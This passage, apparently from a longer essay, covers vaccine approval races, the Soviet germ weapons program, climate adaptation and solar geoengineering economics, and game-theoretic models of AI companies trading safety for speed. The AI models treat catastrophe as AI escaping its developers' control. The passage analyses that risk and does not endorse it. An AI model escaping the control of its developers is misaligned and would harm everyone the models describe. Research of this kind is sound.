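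The FDA said in June 2020 that it would expect a vaccine to prevent at least half of cases. In October, despite White House resistance, it asked for about two months of safety data after the final dose, which ruled out authorization before the presidential election on November 3. In September, nine competing companies had jointly promised to seek approval only after large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. This promise was easy to trust because a company that broke it would still have needed FDA authorization.

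Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine on August 11, before its large trial had begun. President Vladimir Putin announced the approval himself. The vaccine was named after the Soviet satellite that reached space before any American one.

| Vaccine | First approval or authorization | Size of the trials completed or analyzed by then | Effectiveness in the large trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | December 2, 2020 (Britain) | About 43,000 people | 95% |
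| Moderna | December 18, 2020 (United States) | About 30,000 people | 94% |
| Sputnik V | August 11, 2020 (Russia) | 76 people | 92%, published in February 2021 |

A small trial can easily miss a serious danger. If a vaccine badly harmed one person in 1,000, a trial that gave it to 76 people would have only a 7 per cent chance of including a victim. Pfizer's trial gave its vaccine to about 21,700 people, enough to include about 22 victims on average at that rate. Even a trial of that size has only about a 20 per cent chance of including a victim of a harm that affects one person in 100,000, so regulators keep monitoring vaccines after approval. That is how they found the rare blood clots linked to the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines.

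Sputnik V worked well, according to the trial its developers eventually published, though some outside scientists questioned inconsistencies in the data. A good outcome doesn't show that the early approval was a reasonable risk. The early approval also gained Russia little. The European Union's drug regulator and the WHO each began a review, but neither approved the vaccine. In a poll by the Levada Center in early 2021, 62 per cent of Russians said they were unwilling to take it. Some of them would have refused any vaccine, so it's hard to say how much the haste added to their unwillingness.

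The American companies raced at least as hard as the Russian developers, with more money at stake. They also had legal protection from most lawsuits over vaccine injuries, so fear of being sued can't explain why they waited for large trials. They probably waited because they could not sell any doses until a regulator with some independence from the government authorized them. In Russia, the regulator was the health ministry, which was part of a government that wanted to be first.

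### The Soviet germ weapons program

No outside regulator oversees secret weapons laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. The United States had renounced them in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons already deterred its enemies. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own program, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the program employed about 60,000 people at its height.

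The convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same thing. The Soviet program may well have had other motives, but to the extent that this belief drove it, Soviet scientists were racing a rival that had already dropped out, as Germany had by 1944 while the Manhattan Project continued. Inspections could have reassured a country that was complying, as well as exposing cheating.

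In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. According to Alibek, workers had removed an air filter and nobody had replaced it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the local Communist Party chief at the time, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. A study by Matthew Meselson and colleagues, published in *Science* in 1994, showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

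Open laboratories have accidents too, so one leak can't show that secret ones have more. But secrecy clearly made this accident worse. Doctors had to treat patients without knowing what had happened, and residents could not sue the laboratory or demand that it close. The Cutter case led to a public investigation within weeks and stricter rules within months, while the Soviet program continued for more than a decade after the leak.

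The convention's record is mixed evidence on whether competition makes technologies inevitable. The Soviet Union signed it and still ran a germ weapons program, which supports the view that states will not hold back on trust alone. Yet the United States did hold back, and the Soviet program never gave the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. Negotiators spent years drafting a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and military secrets without catching cheats. The concern about missing cheats is hard to dismiss, because much of the equipment in a germ weapons plant can also make vaccines.

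## Climate adaptation: where markets act and where they do not

Governments paid for the Covid vaccines and the germ weapons because they badly wanted both, but adaptation to a warmer climate often has no such buyer. Many coasts that need a sea wall still lack one, although people have known how to build them for centuries. Some kinds of adaptation have spread quickly and others hardly at all, depending mostly on who benefits and whether they can pay.

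### When the buyer gets the benefit

A family that buys an air conditioner enjoys most of the benefit itself, so manufacturers have good reason to compete for its money. To find out how many lives home cooling saved in the United States, the economists Barreca, Clay and colleagues (2015), in *Adapting to Climate Change*, matched each state's monthly death counts from 1900 to 2004 with its daily temperatures. They compared, say, an unusually hot July in Illinois with other Julys in Illinois, after allowing for whatever was happening nationwide that month. Over the century, days that averaged above 80°F (27°C) became about 70 per cent less deadly, which meant about 14,000 fewer deaths a year. Almost all of the change came after 1960. (In the version that Barreca and colleagues published in 2016, the decline was 75 per cent.)

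Home air conditioning explained essentially the whole decline, while access to doctors and to electricity showed no clear effect. Air conditioners were not randomly assigned, so people in the states that bought more of them might have become hardier for some other reason. But the pattern of deaths is what we would expect if cooling itself saved the lives. Air conditioning made no difference to deaths on cooler days or in car accidents, and it protected people over 65 more than younger people.

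Even here the market did not reach everyone without government help, because an air conditioner needs electricity. In 1930, 85 per cent of non-farm homes in America had power, compared with 10 per cent of farmhouses, which utilities saw little profit in connecting. The federal government began lending money for rural lines in 1935, and by 1956 nearly all farmhouses had electricity.

Seed companies also respond to heat. The economists Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry found that American crop research shifted toward the crops that extreme temperatures increasingly threatened. They estimated that this shift offset about 20 per cent of the loss in American farmland value that climate trends since 1960 would otherwise have caused. Companies do less research for farmers who can't afford new seed every year, and governments and charities have paid for much of the work on drought-tolerant maize for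 small farms in Africa.

Insurance is a less certain case. Suppose 1,000 houses each have a 1 per cent chance a year of suffering $200,000 of damage. If the cause is kitchen fires, the insurer pays out about $2 million in a typical year. If the cause is a flood that hits all 1,000 houses at once, the average cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $200 million in a bad one. To cover floods, the insurer must keep much more money in reserve, and it passes that cost on to customers. Private insurers largely stopped offering flood cover in the United States after the Mississippi flood of 1927, and Congress created a public scheme in 1968.

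### When nobody can send a bill

A sea wall protects every house behind it, including those whose owners paid nothing. Suppose a wall costs $5 million and saves each of 1,000 households $20,000. It would leave the town $15 million better off, but no household would buy it alone, and each would prefer to let the others pay. The UN Environment Programme has estimated that every $1 spent on coastal protection can prevent $14 of damage, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Developing nations at risk as climate adaptation finance lags* (2025). A return like that would normally attract investors, but they can't collect it unless a government taxes the people behind the wall.

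Storm warnings have the same problem, since a forecaster who warned only paying subscribers would leave most people in danger. In 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. The government and the Red Crescent then organized volunteers to carry warnings from house to house, and built shelters. When another very strong cyclone struck in 2007, it killed about 3,400 people by the official count. Rivalry between countries had little to do with this improvement. A country doesn't become weaker when its neighbor gets better storm warnings, so it is under no pressure to catch up.

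Poor countries have the further difficulty that their governments can't raise enough tax. UNEP's *Adaptation Gap Report 2026*, released in November, estimates that developing countries will need $305 billion a year by 2035, or $420 billion after inflation. Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered* sets out how much money might be available:

| Money for adaptation in developing countries | Billions of dollars a year |
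|---|---|
| Estimated need by 2035, after inflation | 420 |
| Public money from developed countries, 2024 | 28 |
| International public money by 2035, if donors triple it as countries proposed in 2025 | 85–120 |
| The same, plus developing countries' own public spending | 154–189 |

The need in the table is mostly for public projects, and private needs could add $260 billion a year. UNEP expects private investors to close only 15 to 20 per cent of the gap for public measures, as allAfrica reports, and developing countries would have to repay some of that money. Loans already make up 55 per cent of adaptation finance, and about half of the lending is on less favorable, commercial terms, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need* (2026).

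The estimates of need are rough. They come partly from national plans, and a government hoping for aid has little reason to understate its needs. But even if the true need were half of $305 billion, the money developed countries provided in 2024 would cover less than a fifth of it. Some of this money may also be poorly targeted. Of 111 investments UNEP examined, only 15 had a strong case as climate adaptation.

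### Protection at someone else's expense

Some adaptation protects the person who pays for it but increases the danger to others, which researchers call a form of maladaptation. When rain fails, for example, a farmer can pump more groundwater. Suppose ten farmers share an aquifer, and extra pumping earns a farmer $100 but lowers the water table, which costs all ten $20 each. Each farmer gains $80 by pumping, whatever the others do. If all ten pump, each earns $100 and loses $200.

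This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players, and the farmers who can afford the deepest wells can keep pumping longest. During California's drought of 2012 to 2016, more than 2,000 households reported that their wells had run dry. In 2014 the state passed a law requiring local agencies to bring pumping under control, which put every farmer in a district under the same limits. It gave the agencies about two decades, so many wells could still run dry in the meantime.

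Air conditioners pump heat out of buildings and into the street. One modeling study of Phoenix, Arizona, found that this could warm the night air by more than 1°C in places, which is worst for people who have no air conditioner. Air conditioning also adds to electricity use. Barreca and colleagues found that getting an air conditioner raised a household's use by about 12 per cent, and they warned in an earlier draft that the spread of air conditioning would speed up climate change because fossil fuels were the cheapest source of energy. Solar power is now often cheaper, and hot afternoons tend to be sunny, so the warning applies less than it did. It still applies to cooling at night in countries that burn a lot of coal.

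Levees can increase losses by making people feel safe. Suppose a river floods 100 houses once every ten years and does $50,000 of damage to each, an average loss of $500,000 a year. The town builds a levee that fails only once a century, and developers build 900 more houses behind it. When the levee fails, the water is deeper and does $100,000 of damage to each of the 1,000 houses. The average loss doubles to $1 million a year. The residents may still think the levee worthwhile, since they have had homes and many dry years, but taxpayers elsewhere will probably bear part of the cost of the disaster.

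A levee can also push floodwater toward the opposite bank, which gives people there a reason to raise their own levee. Both sides may then spend a lot of money and still face about the same flood risk as before. This is closer to an arms race than anything else in ordinary adaptation, though neither side needs to wish the other harm.

### The free driver

Solar geoengineering, which means reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, differs from all of these because one country could change the climate for everyone. The most studied method is to spread reflective particles in the stratosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this and cooled the Earth by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman 2015) cites an estimate that offsetting this century's projected warming might cost about $8 billion a year,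 which many governments could afford.

Cutting emissions suffers from free riders, who let others pay. Weitzman calls the opposite problem the free driver. When an action is cheap enough for anyone to take alone, whoever wants the most of it decides for everybody. Suppose countries A, B and C want 0.5, 1 and 2 degrees of cooling, and each can add cooling but not remove it. A provides 0.5, B raises the total to 1, and C raises it to 2, which is more than A or B wanted. This can happen even if every country understands its own interests perfectly, whereas the unilateralist's curse comes from misjudgment.

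How bad this is depends on whether too much cooling is worse than too little. Weitzman suggests treating it as three times as bad. Suppose a country loses 1 point for each degree of cooling it wants and doesn't get, and either 3 points or 1 point for each degree it gets and doesn't want. The three countries' combined losses are then:

| Degrees of cooling | Loss if too much is three times as bad | Loss if both are equally bad |
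|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

If too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, the free driver leaves the three countries more than twice as badly off as they would be with no geoengineering. If both errors are equally bad, the countries are better off with the free driver than with no geoengineering, though 1 degree would be better still.

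Weitzman's remedy is a vote in which three-quarters of the world's population must support any increase in cooling, but a quarter can reduce it. If the three countries have equal populations, all of them will agree to go from 0 to 0.5. B and C would like to go on to 1, but they have only two-thirds of the votes, so the vote settles on 0.5, the level with the smallest combined loss in the middle column. He proves that the vote always minimizes the combined loss if the required majority reflects how much worse too much cooling is than too little. He admits the proposal is naive, since countries seldom let an international vote bind them. C in particular would have to accept a quarter of the cooling it wants when it could have all of it.

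The free-driver problem assumes that nobody can undo the cooling. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) argues that a country could cancel it by releasing warming gases such as methane, and that countries opposed to the cooling probably would. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) objects that Weitzman's game also leaves out sanctions. Counteraction and sanctions would both make the free driver less powerful, but they would not necessarily make anyone safer. In a laboratory game reported in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), players cooled too much when nobody could reverse it, and allowing them to counteract one another caused further heavy losses.

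The free driver would also have to keep its planes flying for decades while others objected, because the particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two. If it stopped suddenly after a long time, the warming it had been masking would arrive very fast. A hostile neighbor might therefore hesitate to shoot the planes down, which gives some protection to a country that has already started. Getting started is harder, and the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's conclusion that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature.

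### An experiment, two companies and several bans

So far, opponents have stopped careful scientists more easily than companies. *Stratospheric controlled perturbation experiment* (Dykema, Keith and colleagues, 2014) proposed studying the risks by releasing a small amount of particles from a balloon, because laboratory tests and computer models can't reveal chemistry that nobody knows about. The experiment, known as SCoPEx, would have released at most a couple of kilograms at a time. In 2021 the Harvard team behind it planned a first flight in Sweden to test the equipment without releasing anything. The opponents included the Indigenous Saami people, who objected that the project did nothing about the causes of climate change (Marcus, *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*). The Swedish host called off the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

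The California startup Make Sunsets began launching balloons of sulfur dioxide in 2022 without waiting for approval. It sells "cooling credits" to people and companies who want to offset their emissions. According to a Washington Post report cited by Cohen in *If You Wanted Proof the Climate Cult Is A Bunch of Folks*, it released just over 240 pounds of the gas in 2025, whereas a noticeable effect on temperature would take millions of tons.

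Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, is a more serious business. It has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particles and the means to spread and monitor them, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). In March, IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported that outdoor tests could begin in April. But a few days into April, Infobae's *Geoingeniería solar* (2026) reported that Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, said the company would not test outdoors until specific rules existed. The company had still not revealed what its particles were made of by then.

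Governments have begun to restrict the practice, though unevenly:

- By the start of 2026, Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida had banned it, and legislators had proposed bans in 34 other states and in Congress. The Environmental Protection Agency was investigating Make Sunsets.
- Mexico's government said in 2023 that it would ban solar geoengineering after Make Sunsets launched balloons there. LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* describes the ban as already issued, whereas the Washington Post report lists it as only proposed.
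- Countries in the UN biodiversity convention agreed in 2010 to a moratorium on large-scale use. It isn't binding, it leaves room for small experiments, and the United States never joined the convention.

State bans can stop a balloon company but not a foreign government's aircraft, and a foreign government is more likely to be the free driver. The bans may also stop the small experiments that could show whether the technique is dangerous. Still, scientists are becoming less wary of the subject. More than 250 people attended a meeting on deliberate climate intervention in Iceland in October 2026, and Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reported that the field was still deeply divided over money, governance and use.

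### Whether anyone would buy it

Private demand for planetary cooling is tiny. Make Sunsets sold $100,000 worth of cooling credits in 2025, according to the Washington Post report that Cohen relays. By December 2026 the company had 13 months of cash left, according to Kloosterman's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026). A buyer of cooling credits gets almost none of the cooling, so the purchase is in effect a donation.

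If cooling saved 1 per cent of output in a large, hot country with an economy of $4 trillion, roughly the size of India's, the country would gain $40 billion a year, five times Weitzman's figure for the cost. No company could expect a comparable gain unless governments paid it. Stardust therefore wants governments as customers, and its promise to wait for rules may lose it few sales, since few governments would buy the service before rules existed. Yedvab compares the company to a drug developer that needs a regulator's approval. But drug regulators can approve or reject each company's product, and nobody yet has that authority over changes to the world's climate.

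Governments have funded research into ways of cooling the planet. In 2025 a British state agency committed about £57 million to this work, including small outdoor experiments. If governments come to want the technology itself, heat may not be their only reason. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage. A government that expects a rival to set the world's temperature has a reason to develop its own system, even if it would prefer that nobody used one. Investors in a company that can sell only to governments would also profit from encouraging that fear.

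## Mathematical models of racing and safety

Weitzman's free driver can act alone because cooling the planet is cheap, but most technological races are expensive. Since the 1970s, economists have modeled how much rivals will spend to win them. Early models covered patent races, where the main danger was wasted money. Later models add the possibility that rushing causes a disaster for everyone.

### Paying for speed

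In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), the economist Glenn Loury modeled several firms competing to make the same invention. Each firm pays for its research at the start, and the more it spends, the better its chance of succeeding in any given year. The first to succeed wins the whole prize.

Suppose two firms compete for an invention worth $1 billion to whichever succeeds first. Each succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year, so either would take five years on average if working alone, and both discount future money at 5 per cent a year. A firm's expected prize in today's money is $1 billion multiplied by its success rate and divided by the sum of both firms' rates and the discount rate. If one firm raises its rate to 0.3, it adds $101 million to its own expected prize and takes $81 million from its rival's. It would therefore pay up to $101 million for a speed-up that is worth only $20 million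 to the two firms together.

Loury showed that each firm in such a race spends more than would be best for the firms as a group. Society may still benefit overall, because customers get the invention sooner, a benefit the firms don't take into account. If the invention is dangerous, though, the faster pace may also make the public less safe.

### Safety as the price of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams gain speed by giving up safety. Each team has an ability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first AI. The probability that this AI works is the winning team's *s*, and if it doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

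A team gets 1 point if its own AI works and nothing if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team's AI works, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins. When *e* is 1, each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be and still win, so it has to work out when the second team would undercut it:

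1. If the second team lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, so its average payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
2. To win instead, the second team must make up the difference in ability, which means choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Its average payoff is then about *s* − Δ.
3. The two payoffs are equal when *s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1, which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give. If the leader were any safer, the second team would undercut it, and if it were less safe, it would be taking risks for no benefit. With a lead of 0.2, halving the enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the chance of a disaster from 80 per cent to 60 per cent.

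In the model, a leader whose advantage is at least as large as the enmity takes every precaution, so a race doesn't have to reduce safety. The alarming results come from teams that hate to lose. At an enmity of 1, where a team considers losing as bad as a disaster, a leader will accept an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If most AI companies would be disappointed by a rival's success but not devastated, a small lead would keep the leader careful. The model also assumes that each team chooses its safety level once, whereas a real company might become more careful as it got closer to building something dangerous.

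### More teams and more information

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's ability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that ability matters a lot compared with cutting corners. When µ is 2, their formulas give these chances of a disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
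| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous, partly because the best team is more likely to have a close rival. More information also increases the danger. A team that knows only its own ability takes risks if it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. When everyone's ability is public, even a very strong team takes risks if another is almost as strong.

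Both patterns have exceptions. If µ is only 0.5 and two teams have an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent when they know each other's abilities and 78 per cent when each knows only its own. If µ is 5, enmity is still 0.5 and each team knows only its own ability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. The winner is then the best of five, so it is less likely to be weak enough to take risks.

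In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to not knowing their own ability, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. AI companies now publish test scores with most new models, so they are probably much closer to the last column.

### Three companies and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a race between three AI companies during a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between making AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three. Finishing early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead over a rival multiplies its odds against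 that rival by 2.5.

Delay makes the companies safer because it gives them time to learn more about safety. Each company therefore weighs how much another month of delay would reduce the danger against what it would lose by waiting. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>. For example, a hazard of 1.39 gives a 75 per cent probability.

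If one rule slowed all three companies equally, a month's delay would cost them only the wait for their profits, which Gan sets at 0.25 per cent a month. The companies would do best to keep slowing until another month removed less than 0.0025 of hazard. A racing company demands much more before it will wait, for two reasons. It counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, since the other two companies bear the rest, and this triples the figure to 0.0075. A month's delay also costs it ground in the contest, which adds another 0.075. The company therefore refuses to wait unless a month removes about 0.083 of hazard, 33 times as much as under the common rule. The results are as follows:

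| | Computing power spent on capabilities | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The unlimited common rule would be drastic, because it nearly stops work on capabilities. AI still advances under it because the companies' computing power doubles every six months. The version that limits the delay to a year is closer to what a government might consider, but it leaves almost an even chance of catastrophe.

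If only one company adopts the 0.06 per cent pace, its rivals cut their spending on capabilities from 50 per cent to 35, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This is about a quarter of the improvement from a common rule. The rivals' reaction depends on how much the prize is worth compared with what the companies keep regardless of who wins. If the prize were smaller, a little restraint by one company would lead the others to speed up.

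Gan also finds that ideal open-source development would work as well as the common rule. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by rushing. Each company's research would also advance the AI that all of them were building, so each would face all the danger its own research added. Real releases are less helpful, because they come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The calculation also covers only the danger of AI escaping its developers' control, not the danger of people deliberately using the published discoveries to do harm.

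In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. In the model, such an accord doesn't slow the race, because finishing early would be worth as much as before. But if the audits led every company to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the companies would respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capabilities. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the probability to 4.1 per cent.

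Companies that put all their computing power into research would have none left for customers. The model leaves out what companies earn before the end of the takeoff period, so in the model they lose nothing by doing this. Real companies need that money, so they would probably speed up less in response to audits than the model predicts.

### What the numbers rest on

The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of companies are judgments about a possible future, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI. Gan also assumes that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capabilities, and then calculates how strongly the contest must reward speed for them to choose that. The model can therefore show only how much difference a common rule would make if competition made companies race that fast, and can't be evidence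 that it does.

A common rule has a smaller benefit if AI is less dangerous to begin with. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe, the rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points. The reduction is 69 points when the starting probability is 75 per cent.

In some cases the calibration fails, meaning that no strength of contest would make companies settle on half their computing power:

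- The takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. If the contest is as strong as in the main scenario, companies then race faster still and spend 95 per cent on capabilities.
- The probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent. Impatience and the danger that each company ignores are then enough to push spending above half, without any contest.
- A year's pause at the start would still leave a probability of catastrophe above about 49 per cent. The main scenario assumes 40.

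Companies might still race in each of these cases, but the main figures would no longer apply. The second case may be plausible, since the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 per cent. However, those researchers weren't asked to assume a full-speed race, so their estimates for one would probably be higher.

The most important assumption is that waiting makes AI safer. If the companies learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow them down. Any reason to doubt that safety researchers would make good use of an extra year is therefore also a reason to doubt these results.

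### Short races and long ones

*To Regulate or Not* (Han et al., 2020) found that the effect of racing on safety depends on how far away the prize is. In its model, developers are either careful or hasty, and they tend to copy whoever is doing better. Hasty developers work faster but may have a disaster in which they lose everything.

In a short race, the prize is worth much more than anything developers earn along the way. Suppose haste makes them 1.5 times as fast, and count winning the prize alone at the careful pace as 1 point. Two equally fast developers share the prize, and a careful one gets nothing against a hasty one. Their average payoffs, adjusted for how soon they finish, are:

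| Chance that haste ends in disaster | Each of two careful developers | A hasty developer against a careful one | Each of two hasty developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

When the risk is 20 per cent, both developers do better by rushing, and there is no dilemma unless outsiders would be hurt too. When the risk is 50 per cent, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is 80 per cent, they are in a stag hunt, and careful behaviour tends to spread because careful developers earn slightly more than those who rush when half the developers are careful. With these speeds, competition makes developers rush against their common interest only when the risk is between about 33 and 78 per cent.

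In a long race, the prize is too distant to matter much, and developers depend more on what they earn along the way. Han and co-authors found that careful behaviour can then spread among developers even where they would do better as a group by taking more risks. A regulator who made them even more careful would leave them worse off. This again counts only the developers' interests, and people who live near a risky laboratory might want the regulation anyway.

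Han and co-authors later used a similar model to study rewards and punishments. They point out that developers who believe they are in a race can cut corners whether or not the race is real. Treating strong AI as a short race without good evidence is therefore risky, although it would be a short race if Amodei's guess that it was one or two years away was right.

### How many rivals are most dangerous

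Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, agree with Armstrong and colleagues that more competitors make a race more dangerous. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed.

Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects that reaching AGI would do the firm more harm than good. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda explains that a firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain how a company can call for regulation of AI while spending billions of dollars to develop it.

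Whether giving firms more resources helps also depends on how many firms there are. More computing power always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, they may use enough of the extra power on safety to lower the risk. Restricting chips could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few firms.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found instead that having two rivals can be the worst case. In this model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but everyone loses if any player loosens them past an unknown limit. Players end up with equally loose restrictions, and the player who most wants to win determines how loose they are.

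With *N* equal players, slightly relaxing safety precautions raises a player's chance of winning by an amount proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*<sup>2</sup>. This falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest with many players. The harm from a catastrophe doesn't depend on the number of players, so adding rivals makes them more careful as long as they value winning much less than survival. Another outcome is always possible, in which all the players are as reckless as they can be, because once one player is completely reckless, the others can't prevent a catastrophe by being careful.

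The two models differ in how a new rival affects the risk. In the earlier one, the limit is a fact about the technology, so ten players who stay at a given level are no more likely to cross it than two. This fits questions like whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which is one of Polborn's examples. AI companies build different systems with different faults, so each new company probably adds some danger of its own. Gan modeled this by giving each company the same hazard regardless of how many there were, and found that the total risk rose from one company to five, even though each might slow down.

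### Laggards and safer technology

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, close races are the most dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that learn about a risky technology over time and can use it early or wait until they understand it better. They show that a state slightly behind its rival can be more dangerous than one that has caught up.

If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard won't use a risky version of the technology unless it catches up. But a capable laggard that badly wants to win may gamble on an unsafe version, because it expects to lose otherwise. If such a laggard catches up, it has less reason to gamble, and the shared risk falls. So a government that uses export controls to keep a determined rival slightly behind might increase the danger to itself.

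Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the laggard in a race gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact is sometimes self-enforcing, because each side loses something if it ends.

Making a technology safer can increase the risk of disaster if rivals respond by using it more recklessly. Suppose two states refuse to use a weapon that has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If engineers reduce that chance to 10 per cent and one state decides that the advantage is now worth the risk, the chance of a disaster rises from zero to 10 per cent. Stafford and colleagues find that this effect can cancel or reverse the benefit of safety improvements when the states are not already using the riskiest technologies.

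In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, the racing companies speed up, but this cancels only about a quarter to a third of the benefit. Someone who funds safety research during a race should therefore expect to lose some of the gain, but would lose all of it only in an unusual situation.

### When firms can watch each other

In all these models, each side expects its rival to race, but in some, neither side can respond if the other slows down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than the capabilities of a firm working at full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm's capabilities stay within what that knowledge can handle. Beyond that, there is a constant risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Pacing here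 means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

Suppose that a year of work at full speed raises a firm's profits by about 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 10 per cent, and that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. In the simplest version of the model, the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far the firms have gone past the safe level. The outcome then depends on that risk:

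- Below 5 per cent a year, the firms race. Racing together makes each firm's profits grow about 5 percentage points a year faster than pacing together, so both think the risk is worth it.
- Between 5 and 10 per cent, both racing and pacing are stable, as in a stag hunt.
- Above 10 per cent, racing is no longer stable. A leader that slows down alone loses about 10 percentage points of growth, and avoiding the danger is now worth more than that.

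In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race less when the technology is more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues instead that each side suffers the same harm from a catastrophe whoever causes it, so the harm doesn't affect its choice between racing and waiting. That argument holds if the rival will create the same danger anyway, but it fails in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the leading firm can lower the risk by slowing down, and its rival may slow down too.

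Faster progress on safety also encourages restraint in this model, since a firm gives up less by advancing only as fast as safety does. If safety advances 80 per cent as fast as a racing firm instead of half as fast, the two thresholds fall to 2 and 4 per cent. But the firms consider only their own profits. The public would also suffer in a disaster, so it might want them to slow down at a far lower risk.

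The middle range depends on how soon a firm would notice that its rival had started racing. Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if rivals see a new system only when a firm releases it. A firm can then race in secret and keep its lead even after the other responds. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 15 per cent, their equation implies that pacing can survive a delay in noticing of about two years when the yearly risk is 6 per cent, but only about five months when it is 5.2 per cent. They suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators see their unreleased systems.

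### Why the models disagree about transparency

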